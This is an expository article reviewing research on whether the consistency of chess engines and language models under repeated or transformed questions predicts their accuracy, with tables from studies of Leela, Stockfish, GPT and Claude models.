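Fluri and colleagues varied how much Leela searched and repeated the check on recommended moves to see how consistency changes with strength. With one node, Leela relies on its network's initial evaluation.

| Search nodes | Changed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
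| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Consistency improved with every increase in search. When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. On average, each doubling of the search removed about 30% of small failures and a little under 50% of those above 0.25. If the trend continued, reducing the small failures by a factor of 100 would take about 6,000 times as much search.

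The researchers used the number of nodes as a measure of strength instead of playing the settings against each other. This is reasonable because everything else about the engine stayed the same. But a consistency score is of little use to an evaluator here, because anyone who can set the amount of search already knows which setting is stronger. The score would be more useful for comparing engines that work in different ways.

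### Equal strength, unequal consistency

Fluri and colleagues made that comparison with Stockfish, another superhuman engine. Their version can evaluate positions with either a small neural network or an older formula written by human experts. They adjusted the amount of search for each method until Stockfish scored about 500 points in a match of at least 1,000 games against Leela. A match of that length measures the score to within about three percentage points, so Leela and the two Stockfish setups were close to equal in strength.

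They also ran the older formula with the same amount of search as the neural network, which makes the formula much weaker. The table shows how often each engine's score changed by more than 0.25.

| Engine | Search nodes | Strength | Recommended moves | Position mirroring | Forced moves | Board transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | Equal | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Stockfish, neural network | 81,000 | Equal | 5.1% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
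| Stockfish, older formula | About 4.1 million | Equal | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Stockfish, older formula | 81,000 | Weaker | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 12.4% |

Leela looks far more consistent than Stockfish, but Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish gives one as soon as a win or loss seems likely enough. Stockfish's scores are therefore more extreme, which makes the differences between its scores larger.

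An engine's failure rate on the transformation check depends partly on the scale of its scores. Suppose a programmer halved each of Leela's scores after it had chosen its move. Leela would play exactly as before, but every discrepancy would be halved. The share of boards that failed the check by more than 0.25 would fall from 0.6% to 0.09%, because only discrepancies originally above 0.5 would still count.

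The two forms of Stockfish make a fairer comparison, because the researchers converted their scores in the same way. When the two were equally strong, the neural network had 1.6 to 3.4 times as many failures above 0.25 as the older formula. When both searched equally, the neural network would win a large majority of games, but the two had similar failure rates on half the checks (recommended moves and position mirroring).

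Even the ranking of the two equally strong versions depends on the threshold. For forced moves, the neural network had more failures above 0.25 but fewer above 0.05 (11.1% compared with 15.6%). Fluri and colleagues conclude that engines' consistency levels "do not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance". They also see slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation. If that is right, engines that search a lot will tend to get higher consistency scores than engines that judge positions well.

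### When deeper search makes Stockfish less consistent

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues compared Stockfish's evaluations of more than 40,000 positions with its evaluations of related positions, such as the same position with the colours swapped. Stockfish deviated from the expected result on every relation they tried. They presented the deviations as possible faults in the program.

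Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, 2025) reran the study and got almost the same results, but doubted that the results mattered. The original study had Stockfish look only 10 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Four strong players, two of them grandmasters, told Martin and colleagues that this was too shallow for any serious use. Many positions were also unlike any in a real game, because a computer had generated them at random.

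In both studies, a pair of evaluations fails only if the difference between them exceeds both an absolute and a relative tolerance. The absolute tolerance is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, the usual unit for an advantage in chess. The relative tolerance is a limit on the difference divided by the combined size of the two evaluations. In the rerun at depth 10, about 31% of colour-swapped pairs failed with tolerances of 10 centipawns and 0.05, and about 10% failed with tolerances of 100 centipawns and 0.5.

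When Martin and colleagues raised the search depth to 15 and 20 on the original positions, failures on swapped colours rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points, while failures on two other symmetries fell by about two points. They had expected a deeper search to reduce these failures. Failures dropped sharply only when they combined a depth of 20 with positions from real games. On 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, an average of 3.4% of pairs failed on one of the symmetries, and almost none differed by more than 30 centipawns.

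A deeper search can reduce consistency by finding the right answer to one version of a position before the other. Suppose White can force checkmate in a position and in its mirror image. A shallow search might miss the checkmate in both and rate each as the same modest advantage for White, which is consistent but wrong. A deeper search might find the checkmate in only one of them. Its evaluations would be more accurate on average but inconsistent, until an even deeper search found the checkmate in both.

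In more than 3% of the random positions, Stockfish's two evaluations were very far apart, and in every such case it had found a checkmate in only one version. As the search depth increased from 10 to 20, the median difference between colour-swapped positions fell from 0.10 to zero, but the mean rose from 3.23 to 3.66. A consistency score based on the mean would therefore have got worse, even though evaluations of a typical pair had become more consistent.

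The result can also depend on the exact search depth. In one position from a game by former world champion Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17. The pair of evaluations passed the consistency test at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20, 22 and 24, and passed again from 25 to 30. The researchers ran 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and for every position they found a depth beyond which the failures stopped. A test at a single depth may therefore record a failure that does not occur at nearby depths, and averaging over several depths would give a steadier score.

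Martin and colleagues traced most of the failures at depth 10 to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish saves time by skipping moves that can't improve on the best one found so far, so the order in which it tries moves affects which ones it skips. Transforming the board changes this order. When the researchers made Stockfish consider matching moves in the same order on both boards, 95% of the differences between randomly generated positions and their colour-swapped versions disappeared, as did 64% of those for Lichess positions. At depth 20, the change eliminated only about 10% and 5% of the differences, respectively, but it reduced about half of them to less than 0.4 pawns.

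Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature, not a bug, because making the order symmetrical would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. They are right about playing strength, but two different evaluations of equivalent positions can't both be correct. Their proposed patch is also an example of how a developer could raise a consistency score without improving the engine.

### Endgames with known answers

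Endgame tablebases are databases that store the calculated result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Researchers can check an engine's choices against them.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) counted Leela's mistakes in endgames with three or four pieces. A move was a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one from much later, each with and without a search of 400 nodes. The table gives the number of mistakes in about 1.58 million positions where one side has a queen and the other a rook.

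| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 141,104 (8.9%) | 3,750 (0.24%) |
| Strong network | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 (0.003%) |

Search made Leela much more accurate here, and it also made Leela more consistent in the tests by Fluri and colleagues. However, the two results come from different positions and different versions of the engine.

Training the network improved accuracy about as much as search did. The weak network with search made only slightly fewer mistakes than the strong network without it. The Stockfish results suggest that consistency may depend mainly on search. If so, the weak network with search would look much more consistent than the strong network without it, despite being about equally accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this.

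*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two engines on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Leela, the slightly more accurate engine, also had lower violation rates in most of the earlier tests. But this is only one pair of engines, and they were using search and scoring positions on different scales when their violation rates were measured.

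No published study appears to have measured consistency and tablebase accuracy on the same chess positions. Both tablebase studies kept only one copy of each set of symmetrical positions, which saves time but removes the pairs that a consistency check needs. Haque and colleagues list checking symmetrical positions as future work. The random boards that Fluri and colleagues rotated had eight pieces, one more than the tablebases cover. Repeating their test with six pieces would show whether the positions an engine scores inconsistently are also the ones it gets wrong.

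The closest evidence comes from games simpler than chess. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examines AlphaZero, the system Leela is modelled on, in games where the value of every position is known. AlphaZero has one output that suggests moves and another that predicts the result. Even when it played optimally, many of its predictions were badly wrong, especially for positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In one example, it chose a winning move while predicting a loss.

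*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports similar results for Connect Four and two sizes of noughts and crosses. It also measures how far AlphaZero's suggested moves differ from those its own predictions would favour. This is a kind of consistency check, and it can expose bad predictions even when the engine wins its games. An engine's results reflect the quality of its moves, while most consistency checks test its evaluations.

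### Language models as chess evaluators

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests six language models on evaluating chess positions in centipawns. The revised version of November 2026 measures accuracy by the average difference between a model's evaluation and Stockfish's. It measures consistency, which it calls stability, by the average difference between a model's evaluations of two related positions. Lower is better for both. Newer models have since replaced these six, which date from 2025.

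The researchers used 500 pairs of positions for each of five tests. One swapped the colours, one reflected the board from left to right, and one rotated a pawnless board by half a turn. A fourth gave the model the same position twice, once in standard chess notation and once in ordinary English. The fifth used positions one move apart and compared the change in the model's evaluation with the change in Stockfish's.

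All six models did so badly on rotation that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. On the other four tests, the rankings by consistency and accuracy agreed except for the first two places. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. With two models swapped and the other four in the same place, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times (1^2 + 1^2)}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.94.$$

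This is a high correlation, but six models are too few to estimate it precisely. Much of it also comes from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, that were far behind the others on both measures. For the remaining four, the correlation is 0.8.

Consistency and accuracy agree partly because of how they are measured. The consistency test on positions one move apart uses Stockfish as its reference, so it partly measures accuracy. Without that test, the correlation between consistency and the accuracy ranking falls to 0.89. Both measures also depend on how large a model's evaluations tend to be. A model that exaggerates every advantage will usually be further from Stockfish, and its own evaluations will also differ more from each other.

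A consistency check can also catch a mistake that the accuracy score misses. In one position, Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 447 centipawns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Black 450. With the colours swapped, White should have had the advantage, but Claude still gave Black 450. The accuracy score for this test doesn't reflect that mistake because it covers only the original position.

### Pairs that disappear from the average

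The averages behind the 0.94 leave out many of the models' worst failures. They exclude any pair of positions if the model declined to evaluate either one or gave it a score so high that it amounted to claiming a forced checkmate.

On rotated boards, this makes the average discrepancy almost meaningless. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary numbers for both positions in 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32, because it claimed a checkmate in 258 pairs and left at least one position unanswered in 210. Hu and colleagues found that the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a bishop or knight, in 14 of the 500 pairs for GPT-5.1 and 8 for DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek looks much more consistent when judged by its average discrepancy, which was 997 centipawns compared with 2,531 for GPT-5.1.

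Counting consistent pairs this way also changes the comparison with accuracy. The table lists the models from most to least accurate. The last row gives the Spearman correlation of accuracy with each measure of consistency, calculated so that a positive number means more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy error (centipawns) | Average discrepancy, four tests (centipawns) | Consistent pairs: colours, reflection and wording | Consistent pairs: rotation |
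|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 78% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 81% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 70% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 82% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 40% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 44% | 10.6% |
| Correlation with accuracy | | 0.94 | 0.54 | −0.49 |

The correlation on the three ordinary transformations is 0.89 without the unanswered and checkmate pairs, but 0.54 with every pair included. Including every pair lowers the correlation mainly because DeepSeek, fourth in accuracy, had the largest share of consistent pairs. Kimi's share is unfairly low because its provider's rate limits caused most of its 455 failed requests, but the correlation is similar without Kimi, at 0.5.

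On rotated boards, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is negative. Grok was the least accurate model but had the most consistent pairs. All six models failed at least 89% of the time and the differences between them were small, so this doesn't mean that accuracy harms consistency. We can't use a check to separate good models from bad ones if every model fails it or every model passes it.

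The models seem to have failed on rotation because they misread the board. They declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of these refusals, they said the position was illegal or impossible, and in 818 they said one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Standard notation lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side, so a half-turn puts the pieces in an unfamiliar order. The positions may also have contributed, since they were unusual even before rotation. The researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns.

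How often a model declines to answer cannot replace a consistency score. The researchers also gave the models 500 positions that were actually illegal. Gemini rejected 96% of them and DeepSeek only 44%, although DeepSeek was more accurate on legal positions. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of every pair alongside any average, which would let readers see whether a model's good score came from consistent answers or only from declining the hard questions.

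### A reference that makes mistakes

The accuracy scores also have a weakness, because Stockfish searched only to depth 10. At that depth, Martin and colleagues found many contradictions in Stockfish's evaluations, particularly on randomly generated positions. Hu and colleagues used positions from random play for the colour, reflection and rotation tests. They removed pairs that Stockfish evaluated clearly inconsistently, but Stockfish can still give both positions in a pair the same wrong evaluation.

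One example shows how a better answer can look worse. It comes from a separate set of positions with only one legal move, which Stockfish searched slightly deeper, to depth 12. Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 637 centipawns, while Gemini and DeepSeek both answered that Black had a forced checkmate. Compared with the depth-12 reference, their answers overstated Black's advantage. But when the researchers later ran Stockfish to depth 18, it found a checkmate for Black in eight moves.

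Errors of this kind probably don't explain why Gemini and Grok came last, since their average errors were hundreds of centipawns larger than Claude's. They matter more for the order of the leading models. Claude and GPT-5.1 were only 32 centipawns apart, and if a deeper search reversed their order, the two rankings would match and the correlation would rise from 0.94 to 1. Endgames with seven or fewer pieces would avoid the problem, because a tablebase gives their true result. Hu and colleagues already asked the models for White's chance of winning and a centipawn score, so researchers could check those probabilities against the tablebase.

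## Is an answer that a model repeats more likely to be right?

A repeated answer is usually more likely to be right, but the advantage varies a lot. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that two recent models were wrong on finance questions about 6% of the time when their answers stayed the same and 34% when they changed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that an older model was wrong on hard science questions 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Both results are for individual questions, whereas most of the forecasting and chess results compared different models.

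Researchers first used repetition to get better answers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer. They assumed that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to various answers. Other researchers then began to treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used a related measure, called semantic entropy, to detect false statements. It groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and measures how spread out the samples are across the groups. An entropy of zero means every sample had the same meaning.

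### When agreement equals accuracy

An evaluator can determine a model's accuracy directly from how often its samples agree if the model's answer frequencies are calibrated. This means that answers it gives 80% of the time are right 80% of the time, answers it gives 20% of the time are right 20% of the time, and so on.

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions and splits its samples 80/20 on each. Two samples for the same question agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, since both can give the common answer or both can give the rare one. If the frequencies are calibrated, the common answer is right on 80% of the questions and the rare one on the other 20%. A single random sample is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68.

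Now suppose the common answer is right on only half of the questions. The samples still agree 68% of the time, but a single sample is right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. An evaluator who treated the agreement rate as the accuracy would overestimate accuracy by 18 points.

The general version has the same form. If a share *q*ₖ of the samples give answer *k*, and answers with that share are right a fraction *c*ₖ of the time, then

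$$\Pr(\text{two samples agree}) = \sum_k q_k^2, \qquad \Pr(\text{one sample is right}) = \sum_k q_k\,c_k.$$

The two are equal if every *c*ₖ equals *q*ₖ. Both describe a single random sample, so someone who always took the most common answer would be right more often, 80% of the time in the calibrated example.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) report that they noticed disagreement rates match error rates in image classifiers before they proved it. They trained pairs of networks on the same images and varied only random details, such as the starting weights. In one experiment, two networks disagreed on about 31% of new images, and each was wrong on about 34%. The disagreement could have been anywhere from zero, if the networks made identical mistakes, to about 67%, if their mistakes never overlapped. The proof works for any source of randomness,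 and they point out that this includes repeated samples from one network.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. An evaluator relies on agreement because the right answers are unknown, but needs those answers to check whether the model is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 image classifiers and found that calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, even on familiar kinds of image, and was worse still on images from a different source.

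Their criticism applies to treating the share of samples that agree as the probability that the answer is right. More agreement may still go with more accuracy, and in the same experiments the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. For example, a model could be right 70% of the time when all its samples agree and 40% of the time when 60% of them do. Agreement would overstate accuracy in both cases, but an evaluator could still use it to decide which answers to check first.

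### How training changes the match

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, taking 50 samples per question. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. On questions where a model gave its most common answer in 70% of the samples, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got fewer questions right.

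Their explanation is that a miscalibrated base model would be missing an easy improvement. If the answers it gives 70% of the time are right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by giving them a little less often. Training should already have made that improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. That condition is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation.

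The explanation no longer applies once developers train a model to earn rewards or satisfy human preferences, as they do with nearly all chatbots. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but the third version, further trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was not. Many of the other chat models they tested were overconfident.

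Written reasoning also caused consistency to differ from accuracy in mathematics, sometimes in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned step by step about school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. An evaluator who treated that share as the probability of being right would have underestimated the models' accuracy.

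Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were trained to reason, with and without a written chain of reasoning. He sampled two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per problem on five sets of questions and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions.

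The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so the two modes failed on different problems. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that each mode got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the other nine showed the same increase.

Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones well. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.94 for the two models on the mathematics problems, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four sets. With reasoning off, it was slightly higher, at 0.95 and 0.96 on the mathematics problems and 0.87 and 0.89 on the other sets. AUROC can stay this high while errors become more repetitive, because it depends on whether right answers repeat more than wrong ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that agreement and accuracy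 rise together across 36 combinations of model and dataset, though it warns that agreement isn't the probability of being right.

### Fifty answers to the same question

Ding found a much weaker link on two sets of difficult questions. He analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The students put each question to a model 50 times. Half of the answers were to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and half were to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. OpenAI released these models in 2025, and newer ones have long outperformed them.

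For each combination of model, prompt and question set, Ding calculated the Spearman correlation between agreement on a question and whether the most common answer was right. All twelve were positive, but they ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the six sets of results for GPQA Diamond. The error rates in the second-to-last column can be calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, at least 80% agreement | Wrong, less than 80% | Correlation |
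|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | About 70% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | About 68% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | About 62% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | About 65% | 0.20 |

The rows for GPT-4.1 and for mini without reasoning cover the same questions. GPT-4.1 was more consistent but no more accurate. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with about 65% for the rest, so agreement did help somewhat to predict accuracy. For mini, the gap between the two error rates was about twice as large.

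The gap for GPT-4.1 may be small because nearly all its answers had similarly high agreement. More than three-quarters passed the 80% mark, so agreement did little to distinguish the correct ones. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may have made the model repeat its answers more often without making it more accurate, but he didn't test this.

Guessing also weakens the link on multiple-choice questions, because no score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates the size of this effect. Suppose a model gets half of a set of four-option questions right because it knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest, with a quarter of its guesses being right. A third of its right answers would then be luck, and even a perfect measure of what the model knows would have an AUROC of only 0.83. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 is equivalent to an AUROC of about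 0.6, so guessing explains only part of the weak correlation. Lucky guesses are rare on AIME, where each question has 1,000 possible answers, and the correlations there were higher, between 0.31 and 0.59.

Some of the agreement on GPQA Diamond also came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 questions, shuffled the options twice and sampled each version 50 times. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every version for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions this drop could be partly chance. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever was in it. An evaluator who asks the same multiple-choice question 50 times without shuffling will therefore count a tendency to pick certain letters as confidence.

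The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which release of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions with fixed releases and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, with average agreement of 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini, and both models were right 48% of the time. The correlations between agreement and accuracy were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, too close to tell apart with so few questions. The repeat therefore supports the finding that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate, but it is less certain that GPT-4.1's agreement was a weaker sign of a correct answer.

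He saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, using ten samples for each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, at 0.94, but its most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet.

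### Other signals from the same model

An evaluator could instead ask the model how confident it is. On 50 science questions, Ding found that mini's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but the uncertainty was too large to say which was better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence consistently did better than agreement in reasoning models, and that combining the two with just two samples worked better than using either alone with many samples.

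A signal that identifies easy questions may not help choose between answers to a hard one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied the probability that a model assigns to its whole response. Responses with higher probability were usually right more often across the questions in a dataset, but among responses to the same question, the more probable ones weren't reliably better.

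Althoubi found the same limit when he tried to improve majority voting by giving more weight to samples with stronger signs of confidence. He tested 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and weighting was never significantly better than counting every sample equally. The weighted and unweighted votes produced the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### How most errors can be consistent

Zhang and colleagues tested two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on questions that were easier for them. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional finance exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

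The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text, rather than repeating it word for word. They made three variants for each kind of change and measured how well the answers to the variants and the original agreed. They counted an answer as consistent if its agreement score was at least 0.8 out of 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
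|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones. But 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, were consistent answers, because the models answered consistently 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues centre their paper on the finding that 60% of errors were consistent. If consistency had nothing to do with correctness, that figure would have been 90%, the same as for all answers. It was much lower, so consistent answers were more likely to be right. Keeping only those answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a cut of about a third.

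The correlation gives a similar picture. With consistent and right answers coded as 1 and the others as 0, the Pearson coefficient is

$$\frac{19{,}579 \times 801 - 1{,}577 \times 1{,}213}{\sqrt{20{,}792 \times 2{,}378 \times 21{,}156 \times 2{,}014}} \approx 0.30.$$

This is within the range that Ding found, although the models, questions and accuracy were very different. The AUROC is about 0.66, since 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were consistent. It would probably be somewhat higher with the full consistency scores, because reducing them to two categories loses information.

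Inconsistency is also a poor reason to reject an answer outright, because two-thirds of the inconsistent answers were right. It would make more sense to have a human check them. The human would review about 10% of all answers and find 40% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter cut-off wouldn't help, because the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% as they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 1. Their scoring rule makes this less surprising than it sounds. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 minus the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores

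$$1 - \frac{-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln 0.25}{\ln 4} \approx 0.59,$$

and the next possible score is 1, when all four agree. Any cut-off between 0.6 and 1 therefore selects exactly the same multiple-choice answers. The evaluator can't demand more agreement than unanimity, except by asking more versions of the question.

The paper's figure for "answer collapse" has a similar explanation. The paper reports that in 942 of the consistent errors (77.7%), the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. But 942 is also the number of consistent errors on multiple-choice questions, where the cut-off already required identical answers. The figure therefore seems to reflect the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, and is of little use for measuring how prone the models were to repeating a wrong answer.

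The share of errors that were consistent was 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts, 58% on the harder one, 60% on an exam in market analysis and 83% on FinQA. All these percentages are less certain than they would be if the 23,170 answers were independent. The answers come from only 800 questions, and a model that misunderstands one question can produce dozens of errors in the table.

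### The errors that remain in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. They counted an error as consistent only if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

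A larger model's errors are harder to find by repeating questions, because a larger share of them are consistent. This doesn't make the model's consistent answers less trustworthy. If a larger model gives more consistent right answers than a smaller one but the same number of consistent errors, a smaller share of its consistent answers are wrong.

Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy distinguishes errors from right answers. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent errors, which is roughly chance level and often below it. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of consistent errors as those on which every sample agreed, since hardly any right answer could have shown more agreement.

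Their results for other methods are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't determine them. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on consistent errors. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.75 to 0.86. The internal activity therefore differed somewhat between right answers and consistent errors, even though the model's samples looked equally consistent in both cases.

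Outside information can also make a model's errors more stable. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 open models on 200 radiology questions and measured how stable each answer was over repeated samples, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models answered from memory, stability averaged 94.9 for right answers and 86.8 for wrong ones. When the researchers added a report from a system that searched a radiology website, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the stability of wrong answers also rose, to 90.6. All the samples for a question used the same report, so a misleading report could have led to the same mistake in each of them.

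### Can a second model catch consistent errors?

Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reveal an error it makes every time, but a different model might disagree with the wrong answer. How often the two models disagree in such cases depends on which models they are and on what counts as a shared error.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the smaller Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with the original one raised the AUROC on consistent errors in all eight of their comparisons, to between 0.81 and 0.93. In a separate test of several possible second models, larger ones helped most, and a model from a different family helped more than one of similar size from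 the same family.

Zhang and colleagues found much more overlap between the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 items that both answered. Both were wrong on 282 items, and on 159 of those both were consistently wrong.

The paper reports that shared errors were 3.54 times as common as expected, but this ratio divides only the 159 shared *consistent* errors by 44.92, the number expected for shared errors of any kind. Dividing all 282 shared errors by 44.92 gives about 6.3. If the two models had similar error rates on these items, each was wrong on about 10% of them, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about two-thirds of the time.

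Comparing models would have exposed some of these failures, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't detect them. By the same estimate, one model was right on about a third of the items that the other got wrong, and an evaluator would have noticed those disagreements. But agreement between the two models would have been much weaker evidence that an answer was right than if their errors had been independent.

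Two models can fail on the same hard questions without sharing misconceptions, since their wrong answers may differ. Ding therefore compared the wrong options that models chose on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce about five matches. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, with 10 matches on 14 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had 6 matches on 12, which could be chance.

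The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found probably has several causes. Their second model was five times as large as the first and would have been able to answer many questions that the first could not. Their questions were also open-ended, which allowed many more wrong answers than a question with three or four options. And they counted an error as shared only if the second model made the same mistake in every sample. A larger model from another developer may therefore be a good check on a small one, while two leading models of similar ability are a weaker check on each other.

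Adding a third model doesn't remove the problem. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models on the radiology questions. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions, so a user who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted those errors.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were marked wrong on the same six of the 46 questions, and on one of those, every model chose D when the key listed B. Ding thinks a minority of the science questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed. If so, some of the "consistent errors" in these studies were right answers, and the share that are right will grow as models make fewer mistakes of their own. An evaluator who finds several good models agreeing on a wrong answer should check the key before counting it as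 an error.

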